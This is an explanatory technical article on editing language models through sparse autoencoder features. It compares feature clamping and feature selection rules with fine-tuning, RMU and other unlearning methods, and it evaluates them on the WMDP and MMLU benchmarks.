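# Editing Models with Sparse Autoencoder Features Instead of Retraining: Precision, Side Effects and Evaluation

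## What a feature-based edit is and what it competes with

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its knowledge and behavior depend on billions of numerical parameters, called weights. Developers often want to make one change to a finished model, such as removing its knowledge of how to make pathogens, correcting an outdated fact or stopping it from flattering users. The standard way is to train the model further. A feature-based edit instead uses an auxiliary network, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), to break the model's internal activity into thousands or millions of features, many of which a person can name. An editor then suppresses, amplifies or rewrites the relevant features.

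### Activations, neurons and features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token it computes a vector, a long list of numbers, and revises that vector layer by layer. The values at any point along the way are the model's activations. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as

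$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the vector that stands for the token at the start. The attention blocks (Attn) mainly carry information from one token to another, while the multi-layer perceptrons (MLP) transform each token's vector on its own and often supply factual knowledge. Since every layer reads the running total, a change to $h$ in the middle of the model reaches all the layers after it.

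Editing a model by switching off the neuron for a concept tends to fail because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each responds strongly to several unrelated concepts. Silencing such a neuron disturbs all of those concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model encodes more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction in activation space, nearly at right angles to the others. Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis, since polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks with enough neurons for every feature. An editor doesn't need to settle this, because what matters in practice is whether directions are better targets for edits than neurons.

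### How a sparse autoencoder is built

An SAE has two layers. The encoder turns an activation vector $h$ into a much longer list of feature activations, one for each entry in a learned dictionary:

$$f_i(h) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot h + b_i^{\mathrm{enc}})$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or present with some positive strength. The decoder rebuilds the vector from the active features, each of which has a direction $v_i$:

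$$\hat{h} = b + \sum_i f_i(h)\, v_i$$

Training adjusts both layers to minimise a loss with two parts, here in the form that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_h\left[\, \|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(h)\, \|v_i\| \,\right]$$

The squared difference penalises poor reconstruction. The sum penalises feature activation, so that training leaves only a handful of features active for each token, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. The factor $\|v_i\|$ stops training from lowering the penalty by shrinking all the activations and lengthening all the directions to match, which would not make the features any sparser. Other designs fix every direction at length one. Some also penalise the number of active features rather than their total strength, because a penalty on strength makes activations too low even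 where the concept is plainly present.

This loss has no term for concepts. After training, a person or another language model reads the passages on which a feature is most active and proposes a label. The features also differ from individual neurons. Templeton and colleagues took a random sample of features from their smallest dictionary and found that, for 82 percent of them, no neuron in any earlier layer had activity that correlated with the feature's above 0.3.

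The reconstruction is never perfect. If $\varepsilon(h)$ stands for whatever the autoencoder misses, then

$$h = \sum_i f_i(h)\, v_i + b + \varepsilon(h)$$

holds exactly, by definition. Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, start from this identity, and most feature-based editing amounts to changing one or a few terms in its sum. The error term can be large. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized production model. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations, which leaves room for as much as a third unexplained. An edit that puts $\hat{h}$ in the place of $h$ throws that remainder away, and so can harm the model before it has touched a single feature.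 Size brought waste as well: some 65 percent of the features in the largest dictionary never became active over a sample of ten million tokens.

### Three places to use a feature

*In the activations, at run time.* During a forward pass, the computation that produces the next token, the editor reads feature $j$ at the chosen layer and sets it to a value $c$. By the identity above, the new activation is

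$$h' = h + (c - f_j(h))\, v_j$$

and everything else in the sum, the error term included, stays as it was. With $c = 0$ this is zero ablation, and the feature's contribution disappears. Clamping uses some other fixed value. A value well above the feature's normal range amplifies the concept. A large negative value, which Muhamed and colleagues use to suppress hazardous knowledge, goes beyond absence, since ReLU never yields a negative activation and the model therefore never meets one in ordinary use. The weights do not change. The encoder has to run whenever the edit is to apply, and anyone who holds the weights can simply leave the edit out.

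A feature-based edit can be made in the model's weights. An MLP block ends in a matrix, and each column of that matrix is a fixed vector that one neuron adds to the residual stream when it is active. An editor can decompose those columns with the SAE's dictionary, subtract the part that lies along the unwanted features and store the result as the new weights. The model then runs without the SAE, and every copy of the edited model includes the change.

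An SAE can guide fine-tuning by measuring how active the chosen features are. The training loss penalises their activity on a forget set, meaning texts about the subject to be removed, and a further term limits how much the model changes on a retain set of other texts. Gradient descent finds the weight changes. This reintroduces the compute needed for training, and although the targeted features are labelled, the weight changes are no easier to interpret than those of any other fine-tuning.

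### The competitors

Full fine-tuning continues training on new examples and may change every weight. The simplest way to remove knowledge with it is gradient ascent, which reverses the training loss on the forget set. In *SoK*, a survey of unlearning methods, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) describe gradient ascent as highly sensitive to its settings and liable to degrade the whole model. Most variants therefore add a loss on a retain set.

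LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to each chosen weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, it trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. LoRA takes fewer resources than full fine-tuning and works with almost any training objective.

RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) fine-tunes a model to change its activations. On the forget set, it pushes one layer's activations towards a meaningless target, usually a random direction, and on the retain set it keeps them close to the original model's. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Their first version, called CUT, pushed activations along a direction meant to represent a novice's ignorance of the subject. They found that it was enough to compute the loss at one layer and update three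 layers.

ELM (erasure of language memory) trains LoRA matrices so that the model's predictions on the chosen subject match those the original model would make if it were less likely to write as an expert. The training loss also includes a term for retaining other knowledge and a term for fluency, so that the edited model still produces readable text when someone asks about the erased subject.

Direct weight editing changes a single fact or a batch of facts by using linear algebra to compute an update to particular MLP matrices, without a general training run. The best-known methods are ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit. This approach suits specific facts, such as who holds an office, better than a whole field of knowledge.

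A dense steering vector is a direction that an editor adds to the activations at run time without decomposing it into features. Editors usually compute it by averaging activations over texts that show a trait and subtracting the average over texts that do not. Two prompts can be enough. Li and colleagues built their novice direction by subtracting the activations for "You are an expert at" some topic from those for "You are a novice at" it. A run-time feature edit also adds a vector, as its formula shows, but the vector comes from a different source, and when the edit is a clamp, the vector's size depends on how active the feature already is.

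Prompting specifies the desired behaviour in the input without editing the model's internals. It is the baseline any internal edit has to beat because it takes so little effort.

| Method | Data | Compute | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Examples of the wanted behaviour, or forget and retain sets | Forward and backward passes, with gradients for every weight | Weights, or a provider's fine-tuning service |
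| LoRA | The same | Forward and backward passes, with gradients only for the added matrices | Weights, or a provider's fine-tuning service |
| RMU | Forget and retain sets | Training of a few layers | Weights |
| ELM | Forget and retain sets, and prompts that name the subject | LoRA training | Weights |
| Direct weight editing | The facts to change, and general text for statistics | A short optimisation and a matrix calculation | Weights |
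| Dense steering vector | Contrasting prompts, from one pair upwards | Forward passes | Activations at run time |
| Prompting | An instruction, perhaps a few examples | A longer input at every call | Text only |
| Run-time feature edit | A trained SAE, and texts for choosing features | Forward passes, plus the SAE at every call | Activations at run time |

These methods have different aims. In their survey, Ren and colleagues define ideal unlearning as producing a model that behaves as if it had been retrained from scratch without the forget set. They distinguish methods that try to remove knowledge from methods that leave it in the model and only keep it out of the output. They put gradient ascent in the first group and RMU, prompting and SAE edits in the second. They classify methods by intention, and they note growing evidence that many methods intended to remove knowledge also only suppress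 it.

### The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration

Researchers had edited models through their activations for years before SAEs, and had trained SAEs on small models. The combination became widely known in May 2024, when Templeton and colleagues published their dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. One of the 34 million features was most active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on photographs of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. When the researchers clamped this feature to ten times its maximum activation, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Another feature was active on errors in program code. Clamping it high made the model report an error in correct code, and clamping it to a negative value made the model give the output that faulty code would have produced without its bug. The researchers had labeled the bridge feature using only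 contexts where it was active, then clamped it in one where it was not, so the experiment tested whether the label matched the feature's causal role.

That same week, Anthropic put the altered model online for 24 hours. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that the model advised users who asked how to spend ten dollars to drive across the bridge and pay the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote one about a car longing to cross the bridge. Anthropic called its intervention a "precise, surgical change". It contrasted the method with system prompts and with fine-tuning, which it described as making a new black box out of an old one.

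That phrase describes the claim under test, which is that a feature-based edit should be narrow (it changes its target and little else), readable (a person can see what it altered) and take few resources. The demonstration supports readability well but provides little evidence about narrowness, because the bridge turned up in replies to most queries, relevant or not. The feature also responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks and to similar bridges, so an edit that suppressed it everywhere would probably affect those as well.

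The compute a feature-based edit requires depends on whether a trained sparse autoencoder (SAE) already exists for the model. Muhamed and colleagues point out that their edits need only forward passes, whereas gradient-based unlearning needs backward passes, and that many applications can share the compute spent on training one SAE. They could use a ready-made SAE with about 16,000 features from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models. For a model without such a collection, somebody has to train an SAE before the first edit.

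### WMDP and MMLU

Most comparisons of methods for removing knowledge use two multiple-choice tests. One of them, WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Experts wrote its questions about precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge, so that the public test would not itself provide dangerous instructions. The first version had 4,157 questions, and the conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25 percent. The benchmark comes with forget sets, made of biology papers and passages from code repositories, which an unlearning method is supposed to use without seeing the questions. To check whether the public questions were a good proxy, Li and colleagues kept back 122 biosecurity questions that they judged too sensitive to publish. Models scored about the same on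 these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning.

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) has the same four-option format and covers 57 subjects, from school history to professional law. Editing researchers use it to measure damage. A good edit lowers WMDP accuracy towards 25 percent, the score expected from random guessing, and leaves MMLU accuracy unchanged. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses both benchmarks, with RMU as a comparison.

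MMLU averages accuracy over 57 subjects, so it can hide large losses in a few of them. When Li and colleagues applied the first version of their method to Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, accuracy fell from 65.5 to 29.3 percent on the biosecurity questions and from 42.9 to 24.9 percent on the cybersecurity questions, while MMLU fell only from 58.5 to 57.0 percent. But accuracy on MMLU's virology and computer security questions dropped steeply, because the edit had also removed harmless knowledge related to its target.

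SAE studies often use a filtered form of both tests. Muhamed and colleagues keep only the questions that the unedited model answers correctly under all 24 orderings of the options, which leaves 522 of 1,273 biosecurity questions and 275 of 1,987 cybersecurity questions. This filter removes lucky guesses, but it also sets the unedited model's score to 100 percent by construction, so filtered scores can't be compared with unfiltered ones. Their damage check for the biosecurity edits uses only 305 MMLU questions, which cover history, geography, computer science and human aging but not virology.

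## Choosing the features to edit

A single conspicuous feature represented the Golden Gate Bridge, but a field such as biosecurity covers many topics, so an editor has to pick a set of features from a dictionary of 16,000 or more. Reading that many labels is slow, and labels can be wrong. Researchers therefore rank features by formula, and the published formulas can yield different features from the same dictionary.

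### Comparing activations on two sets of texts

The simplest rule counts how often a feature is active. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, used it to look for features tied to bioweapons. For a set of texts $D$ with $|D|$ tokens, the firing frequency of feature $i$ is

$$p_i(D) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{t \in D} \mathbf{1}\left[f_i(h_t) > 0\right]$$

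where the bracket counts 1 if the feature is active at token $t$ and 0 otherwise. They discard every feature whose frequency on the retain set exceeds a cut-off such as 0.01, rank the rest by frequency on the forget set, and take the top $N$. Their forget set is the collection of biology papers that comes with WMDP, and their retain set is WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The cut-off removes anything active on more than one token in a hundred of ordinary prose, which should dispose of features for grammar and common words. Strength plays no part: an activation of 0.1 counts as much as one of 10.

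CRISP, a method that uses SAE features to guide fine-tuning, brings strength in at a later step. Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *CRISP*, first count the tokens on which each feature is active, $\phi_i(D)$, and take the difference between the two sets:

$$\Delta\phi_i = \phi_i(D_{\text{forget}}) - \phi_i(D_{\text{retain}})$$

They keep the $k$ features with the largest difference. For each of those they add up the activations over each set and divide one sum by the other:

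$$\rho_i = \frac{\sum_{t \in D_{\text{forget}}} f_i(h_t)}{\sum_{t \in D_{\text{retain}}} f_i(h_t) + \epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. A feature stays on the list if $\rho_i$ reaches a threshold $\tau$. The count difference favours features that are common in the target texts, and the ratio threshold then removes those that are nearly as active elsewhere.

The choice of retain set matters at least as much as the formula for scoring features. Ashuach and colleagues contrast abstracts on expert-level virology with abstracts on general biology, while Farrell and colleagues contrast bioweapons-related papers with Wikipedia. A feature for cell cultures will rarely activate on Wikipedia but often on the forget set, so the comparison with Wikipedia can select it for editing even though the knowledge is harmless. A retain set of general biology makes this mistake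 much less likely.

A rule based on squared activations comes with a theoretical justification. Muhamed and colleagues use it in their method, Dynamic SAE Guardrails (DSG), and they start from Fisher information, a statistical measure of how sharply a set of data pins down a parameter. They treat the activation vector as a random draw from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centred on the SAE's reconstruction, with the same variance $\sigma^2$ in each of its $d$ dimensions. They hold the encoder fixed and let the decoder's directions vary freely. The gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the direction $v_j$ is then the reconstruction residual multiplied by $f_j(h)/\sigma^2$. The residual has an expected squared length of $d\sigma^2$, so the total Fisher information for that direction is

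$$\mathrm{tr}(\mathcal{I}_{jj}) = \frac{d}{\sigma^2}\, \mathbb{E}_h\left[f_j(h)^2\right]$$

Since $d$ and $\sigma$ are the same for every feature, ranking features by mean squared activation is the same as ranking them by Fisher information. But this result is about reconstructing activations and has no term for what the model writes. Muhamed and colleagues add a theorem about output, which measures how far the output distribution moves, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, when the editor sets a feature to zero:

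$$\mathrm{Influence}_D(j) = \frac{\|u_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\, \mathbb{E}_D\left[f_j(h)^2\right]$$

Here $u_j$ is the shift in output per unit of activation. The theorem assumes that outputs are Gaussian and that each feature shifts them linearly, with the same $u_j$ in every context and in both sets of texts. A real language model outputs probabilities over tokens, and its later layers respond nonlinearly, so the formula is at best an approximation.

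The theorem supports the first step of the procedure better than the second. In the first step, Muhamed and colleagues compute an importance ratio for each feature and keep those at or above the 95th percentile for biosecurity, or the 90th for cybersecurity. With a dictionary of about 16,000 features, that leaves roughly 800 or 1,600. The ratio compares a feature's influence on the forget set with the same feature's influence on the retain set, so the unknown factor $\|u_j\|^2$ cancels. The second step sorts the remaining features by their score on the forget set and takes the top few. This sort compares different features, whose sensitivities may differ widely, and the theorem doesn't justify ignoring those differences. The theorem also describes setting a feature to zero, whereas DSG clamps features to large negative values, well outside the range the theorem's assumptions cover. When Farrell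 and colleagues set a biology feature to zero on a test question, they saw no noticeable change in the model's answer.

### A case where the rules disagree

Suppose the forget set and the retain set have 1,000 tokens each, and an editor wants to choose one of three invented features.

| Feature | Active on forget set | Active on retain set | Count difference | Activation ratio | Mean square on forget set |
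|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory methods | 200 tokens, strength 1 | 8 tokens, strength 1 | 192 | 25 | 0.2 |
| Airborne transmission | 20 tokens, strength 10 | 1 token, strength 1 | 19 | 200 | 2.0 |
| Technical prose | 300 tokens, strength 2 | 100 tokens, strength 2 | 200 | 3 | 1.2 |

The frequency rule with a cut-off of 0.01 removes technical prose, which is active on a tenth of the retain set. Laboratory methods then ranks above airborne transmission, 0.20 to 0.02. CRISP's rule, with $k = 2$ and $\tau = 10$, also selects laboratory methods. It first keeps the two features with the largest count differences, technical prose and laboratory methods, and then removes technical prose because it fails the ratio test. Airborne transmission would have passed that test easily, but it is excluded at the first step.

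Squaring the activations changes the result. The ratios of mean squares are 25 for laboratory methods, 2,000 for airborne transmission and 3 for technical prose. If the percentile threshold falls between 3 and 25, laboratory methods and airborne transmission pass it, and airborne transmission ranks first, with 2.0 against 0.2. Both features have a total activation of 200 on the forget set, but squaring gives more weight to activation concentrated in a few places.

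Clamping the laboratory feature wherever it is active would alter one in five tokens in the forget set, many of them presumably in harmless descriptions of method. Clamping the transmission feature would alter one in fifty. Whether either edit would remove any dangerous knowledge can't be determined from the table, which only measures when features are active and not how they affect the model.

### Reading a feature's direction

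PISCES, which edits the model's weights, selects features by what they would add to the output. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, multiply each feature's direction by the unembedding matrix $E$, the matrix that turns the model's final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

$$s_i = E\, v_i$$

The result is a list of tokens that the feature's direction would make more or less likely. If the tokens at the top or bottom of the list are mostly words for the target concept, the feature becomes a candidate. The search runs automatically across all layers and needs no forget set or retain set. A person then inspects and filters the candidates.

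Gur-Arieh and colleagues chose this approach because earlier work had shown that it predicts a feature's causal influence on the output better than rules based on inputs. However, the product $E v_i$ measures only a feature's direct contribution to the final scores, so it misses much of the effect of an early-layer feature, which passes through the layers in between. The rule also suits concepts with a distinctive vocabulary, such as Harry Potter or guns, but knowledge of how to make a virus more transmissible may be expressed largely in ordinary laboratory words in a particular order, which would be harder to recognise in a list of tokens. Because the features are also filtered by hand, two editors could end up with different sets.

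### Detecting a concept and causing it

A feature can reliably detect a concept in the input and still have little effect on whether the model writes about it, because training ties the feature's encoder weights to its direction only through reconstruction. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, call features that mainly capture patterns in the input "input features" and those with an understandable effect on the output "output features". They scored features for both roles and found that features rarely score high on both. Steering improved two- to threefold after they filtered out features with low output scores. All three also worked on CRISP, which nonetheless selects features by activation.

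Amplifying a feature at every token requires the right direction, but it doesn't matter when the feature would have been active without the edit. A clamp that applies only where the feature is active also depends on the encoder, which determines where the edit happens.

Farrell and colleagues tested whether a feature's direction matters separately from its encoder. They kept the encoders of their ten chosen features as detectors, but whenever one became active they clamped a randomly chosen feature instead, which pushed the activations along an unrelated direction. On Gemma-2-2b-it, a small instruction-tuned model, this removed far less knowledge and did more damage to general text prediction, so the chosen directions evidently mattered there. On the older Gemma-2b-it, random directions worked as well as the real ones. The edit to that model may therefore have only detected biology questions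 and disrupted the model's processing of them, without locating the knowledge. Farrell and colleagues also tried features picked at random from those active on a single test question. Some had no effect, and others suppressed the answer but had large side effects. Only the biology features suppressed it without large side effects, so selection does matter, even though random directions sometimes work as well as chosen ones.

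Labels are another source of error because they usually describe only the passages where a feature is most active. In CRISP, a feature labelled "flower" is also active on text about viral replication, and one labelled "financial crisis" is also active on text about poisoning and terrorism. An editor searching labels for biosecurity would miss both features. If they were selected by formula instead, suppressing them might also change how the model writes about gardens or banks.

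A label based on a feature's strongest examples can be accurate but still leave out weaker activations that an edit will also change. Farrell and colleagues studied a feature that responds to natural selection, mutation and fitness, with activations of up to 10.88 on the WMDP texts. On ordinary web text, it peaks at 2.6, on passages about adaptation, survival and advantages. Their clamp sets the feature to the same negative value wherever its activation is above zero, so a passing remark about a competitive advantage can trigger the full edit.

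### Whether the dictionary contains the concept

All of these rules rank only the features the SAE has learned. If the SAE has no feature for a concept, or has split it among features that also represent other things, the top-ranked feature may still be a poor one to edit. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that PISCES depends on the SAE having coherent features for the concept, and it did worse at erasing "uranium" than "golf". Farrell and colleagues suggest that larger dictionaries with more specific features might help.

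The features in an SAE's dictionary also depend partly on the random starting point of its training. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations of Llama-3-8B from different starting points and found that only 30 percent of features recurred from one run to another. A feature usually counts as recurring if some direction in the other dictionary has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. By that standard, an editor who retrained the SAE could lose most of the features on their list. Delisle and Tan (2026) start from this result in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, but they also cite work from 2026 which found that the spaces spanned by groups of features largely do recur, so the instability is milder than the 30 percent figure suggests. Both dictionaries may contain the same information but divide it into features differently.

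In several models, Delisle and Tan found that the features that matter most to the model are less likely to recur in another training run than features drawn at random. They trained SAEs on ten models, using a TopK design that keeps the 64 largest feature activations at each token and sets the rest to zero. They measured a feature's importance by how much the model's prediction error rose when they zeroed that feature in the reconstruction. In five models, including GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B, an average of between 43.5 and 48 of the 50 most important features failed to recur in another run, compared with an expected 19 to 27 of 50 features drawn at random.

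They trace this to massive activations, which are extremely large values that early layers write into a few dimensions, often at particular tokens, and which serve to attract attention. In the middle layers of the ten models, these values put between 70 and 99.9 percent of all the variance along a single direction. An SAE can reproduce a signal of size $x$ along that direction, $v$, with one feature that points the same way. It can also use two features that each point partly elsewhere:

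$$x\,v = \frac{x}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{v + w}{\sqrt{2}} + \frac{x}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{v - w}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Here $w$ is any direction perpendicular to $v$. The $w$ parts cancel, so the reconstruction is perfect for any of the infinitely many choices of $w$. TopK training doesn't favor any of them, so different runs end up with different ones. If an editor removes one of the two features, the other's $w$ part no longer cancels and enters the model as noise. Delisle and Tan confirmed in four models that this noise causes most of the damage. Removing only the part of a feature perpendicular to the dominant direction reproduced 88 to 100 percent of the effect of removing the whole feature. This damage can make a feature seem essential to the model even when it represents nothing in particular.

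A penalty on activation strength favours the single aligned feature over the pair, because the pair needs a total activation of $\sqrt{2}\,x$ where the single feature needs only $x$. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty for GPT-2, recurrence among the top 50 features rose from 6.4 to 94.9 percent, with almost no change in reconstruction quality. They also tried removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised recurrence among the top 50 to between 73 and 99.5 percent, but recurrence across whole dictionaries stayed between 44 and 68 percent. Massive activations therefore explain the instability among the top-ranked features, but not most of the instability across whole dictionaries.

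They also make reconstruction scores a poor guide to how much of the model an SAE's dictionary covers. The SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 percent of the total variance, but nearly all of that variance lay along the dominant direction. Outside that direction, where Delisle and Tan locate the content, the SAE left 33 percent of the variance unexplained.

The problem probably affects existing knowledge edits less than one would expect from these numbers. Farrell, Ashuach, Muhamed, Gur-Arieh and their colleagues all worked with small Gemma models, and Gemma-2-2B was one of two models in which the most important features recurred more often than the rest, at 87 percent. Also, none of their rules ranks features by how much damage ablating them causes. Features that reconstruct a signal present in almost any text should be active on the retain set too, so a frequency cut-off or a ratio would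 tend to exclude them. The warning applies more strongly to anyone who selects features by ablation damage, a common practice in research that traces how models compute their answers.

### The case for using neurons instead

If dictionaries are unstable and incomplete, an editor might prefer units that belong to the model itself. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went much further, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition, an explanation he had helped to promote, was the wrong explanation for neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things. He now attributes most of these apparent mixtures to weak tools, flawed architectures and a process he calls recursive generalization,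 in which a neuron starts by detecting one concept and comes to detect related ones. For example, one language neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in an early image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He reads it as a detector of V shapes. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that about 90 percent of neuron poles (the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation) have one main function, about 7 percent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. He presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

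IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* quotes Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, as calling the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability." It also reports his complaint that Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. That complaint is hard to dismiss, because a generous enough description can make almost any mixture look like one concept. Zvi Mowshowitz called the essay a solid contribution but objected to comparing the essay's 90 percent with the 1.7 percent of neurons that Cammarata's project at OpenAI had interpreted in 2023. The older figure comes from GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a closer comparison, reporting that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2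 XL. That is still a large rise, though better tools and a different standard may both have contributed to it.

Two studies in November 2026 supplied more evidence. Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), concludes that neurons are sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a project in Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines both when neurons are active and what they add to the output. In the cases it sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description based on the neuron's activations does not mention "John", much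 as labels based on inputs can miss what an SAE feature does.

How far this argument applies depends on where the edit is made. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that models compress extra features into the residual stream, where the need for space is greater, but not into MLP neurons, because compression everywhere would create too much interference. If she is right, the edits by Farrell, Muhamed and Ashuach and their colleagues, which use SAEs on the residual stream, still need a dictionary. The case for PISCES would be weaker, because it decomposes MLP weights on the grounds that single neurons mix several concepts.

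A neuron can be easy to interpret and still be a poor target for an edit. According to Cammarata, a neuron with one main function often has minor secondary functions, and silencing the neuron would remove those too. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Removing a single fact this way would therefore require altering many neurons that the model probably also uses for related knowledge.

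## Suppressing knowledge while the model runs

The quickest way to use the chosen features is to apply them while the model runs. Each feature sets the direction of the change, but the editor must still choose its size and the tokens where it applies. Published methods differ mostly in these two choices.

### Four operations on a feature

For example, a two-dimensional activation vector might be $h = (5, 5)$, and a feature might have direction $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ and activation 4. The direction has length one, so the feature contributes $4v = (2.4, 3.2)$ to the vector.

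Zero ablation subtracts that contribution and leaves $(2.6, 1.8)$, a distance of 4 from the original. Clamping to −20 gives

$$h' = h + (-20 - 4)\,v = (5, 5) - (14.4, 19.2) = (-9.4, -14.2)$$

which is a move of length 24, six times as far. The original vector was about 7 units long. The clamped vector is about 17 units long and points almost the opposite way.

Scaling multiplies the activation by a fixed factor. A factor of −5 also turns 4 into −20. Adding a direction means adding a fixed multiple of $v$, here $-24v$, at every token, which doesn't require running the encoder. Scaling, clamping and adding have the same effect at this token, but they differ where the feature is weak or off. The table shows how far each operation moves the vector.

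| Feature's activation | Zero ablation | Scaling by −5 | Clamping to −20 where active | Adding −24v everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 20.1 | 24 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

Clamping treats a weak activation almost like a strong one, but the size of its edit grows more slowly with activation than scaling's does. At an activation of 40, clamping moves the vector by 60, while scaling moves it by 240. Farrell and colleagues tried both and found that clamping removed a similar amount of knowledge with fewer side effects, especially when they edited several features at once.

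Zero ablation doesn't remove all of $h$'s component along $v$. That component is 7 units long, and the SAE attributes only 4 of them to this feature. Zero ablation leaves the other 3, which come from other features that partly point the same way, from the bias or from the reconstruction error.

The reconstruction error also matters if the editor passes the SAE's reconstruction to the next layer in place of the original vector. If the SAE reconstructs $(5, 5)$ as $(4.5, 5.5)$, that alone shifts the vector by $(-0.5, 0.5)$. For zero ablation of a set of features $S$, the total change is

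$$h' - h = -\sum_{j \in S} f_j(h)\, v_j - \varepsilon(h)$$

and the last term is present at every token, including tokens where none of the chosen features is active. Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026), in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, found that passing on the reconstruction harmed performance on the retain set and on general knowledge before they had removed any feature. Careful implementations therefore keep the original vector and add only the difference that the edit makes, as in the clamp above.

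### One feature and one exam question

Farrell and colleagues published the first detailed test of clamping as a way to remove hazardous knowledge. Gemma-2b-it answered 560 of the 1,273 WMDP biosecurity questions correctly, but only 172 under every ordering of the options. Farrell and colleagues tested removal on those 172. They trained their own SAEs for this model and began with feature 9163 at layer 9 of 18, the natural selection feature described earlier.

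One of the questions asks what it means that captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats living close to people. The correct option, A, is that human activity exerts selective pressure. The feature was active mainly on the words of that option. Farrell and colleagues clamped the feature to values from 0 to −200 and recorded the probability the model gave each answer. At zero, the model still gave A a probability above 0.99, and little changed down to −5. Between −10 and −15, the probability of A fell and the probability of C rose. By −18 to −20, the model gave C a probability above 0.99.

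The edit did little damage in that range. Farrell and colleagues measured damage as added loss, the rise in the model's prediction error over 50,000 tokens of ordinary web text. Stronger clamps barely changed the four probabilities further but raised the added loss by several orders of magnitude, although it remained low in absolute terms. Accuracy on unrelated MMLU subjects did not drop for clamps down to −30.

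The edit began to work only when the feature was clamped outside its natural range. The feature's highest activation on the WMDP texts was 10.88, and the answer flipped when the feature was clamped to a negative value nearly twice as large in magnitude. If the feature had been the model's only record of the relevant fact, setting it to zero should have been enough.

The clamp made the model answer wrongly in 19 of the 24 orderings of this question, and for other questions and features the number ranged from 2 to 24. A model that gives C a probability above 0.99 isn't guessing, even though 5 correct answers are close to the 6 or so expected from guessing and therefore look like successful removal. Farrell and colleagues leave open whether such an edit destroys the old knowledge or replaces it with a new, wrong belief. It's also possible that the model lost no knowledge about bats. The feature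 was active mainly on the text of option A, so the clamp may have garbled that option and caused the model to reject it.

### Many features compared with RMU

A single feature covers only a few questions. To remove more of the subject, Farrell and colleagues moved to Gemma-2-2b-it and the ready-made Gemma Scope SAE at layer 3. They clamped 10, 20 or 50 features at once to values between −1 and −100, and compared the results with those from RMU at a range of settings.

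The SAE edit and RMU could both bring accuracy on the biosecurity questions down to similar levels. When they did, the SAE edit lowered accuracy on the unrelated MMLU questions more than RMU did, but it added less loss on ordinary web text. Using 10 features added less loss than using 20 or 50, but the number of features made no clear difference to MMLU accuracy.

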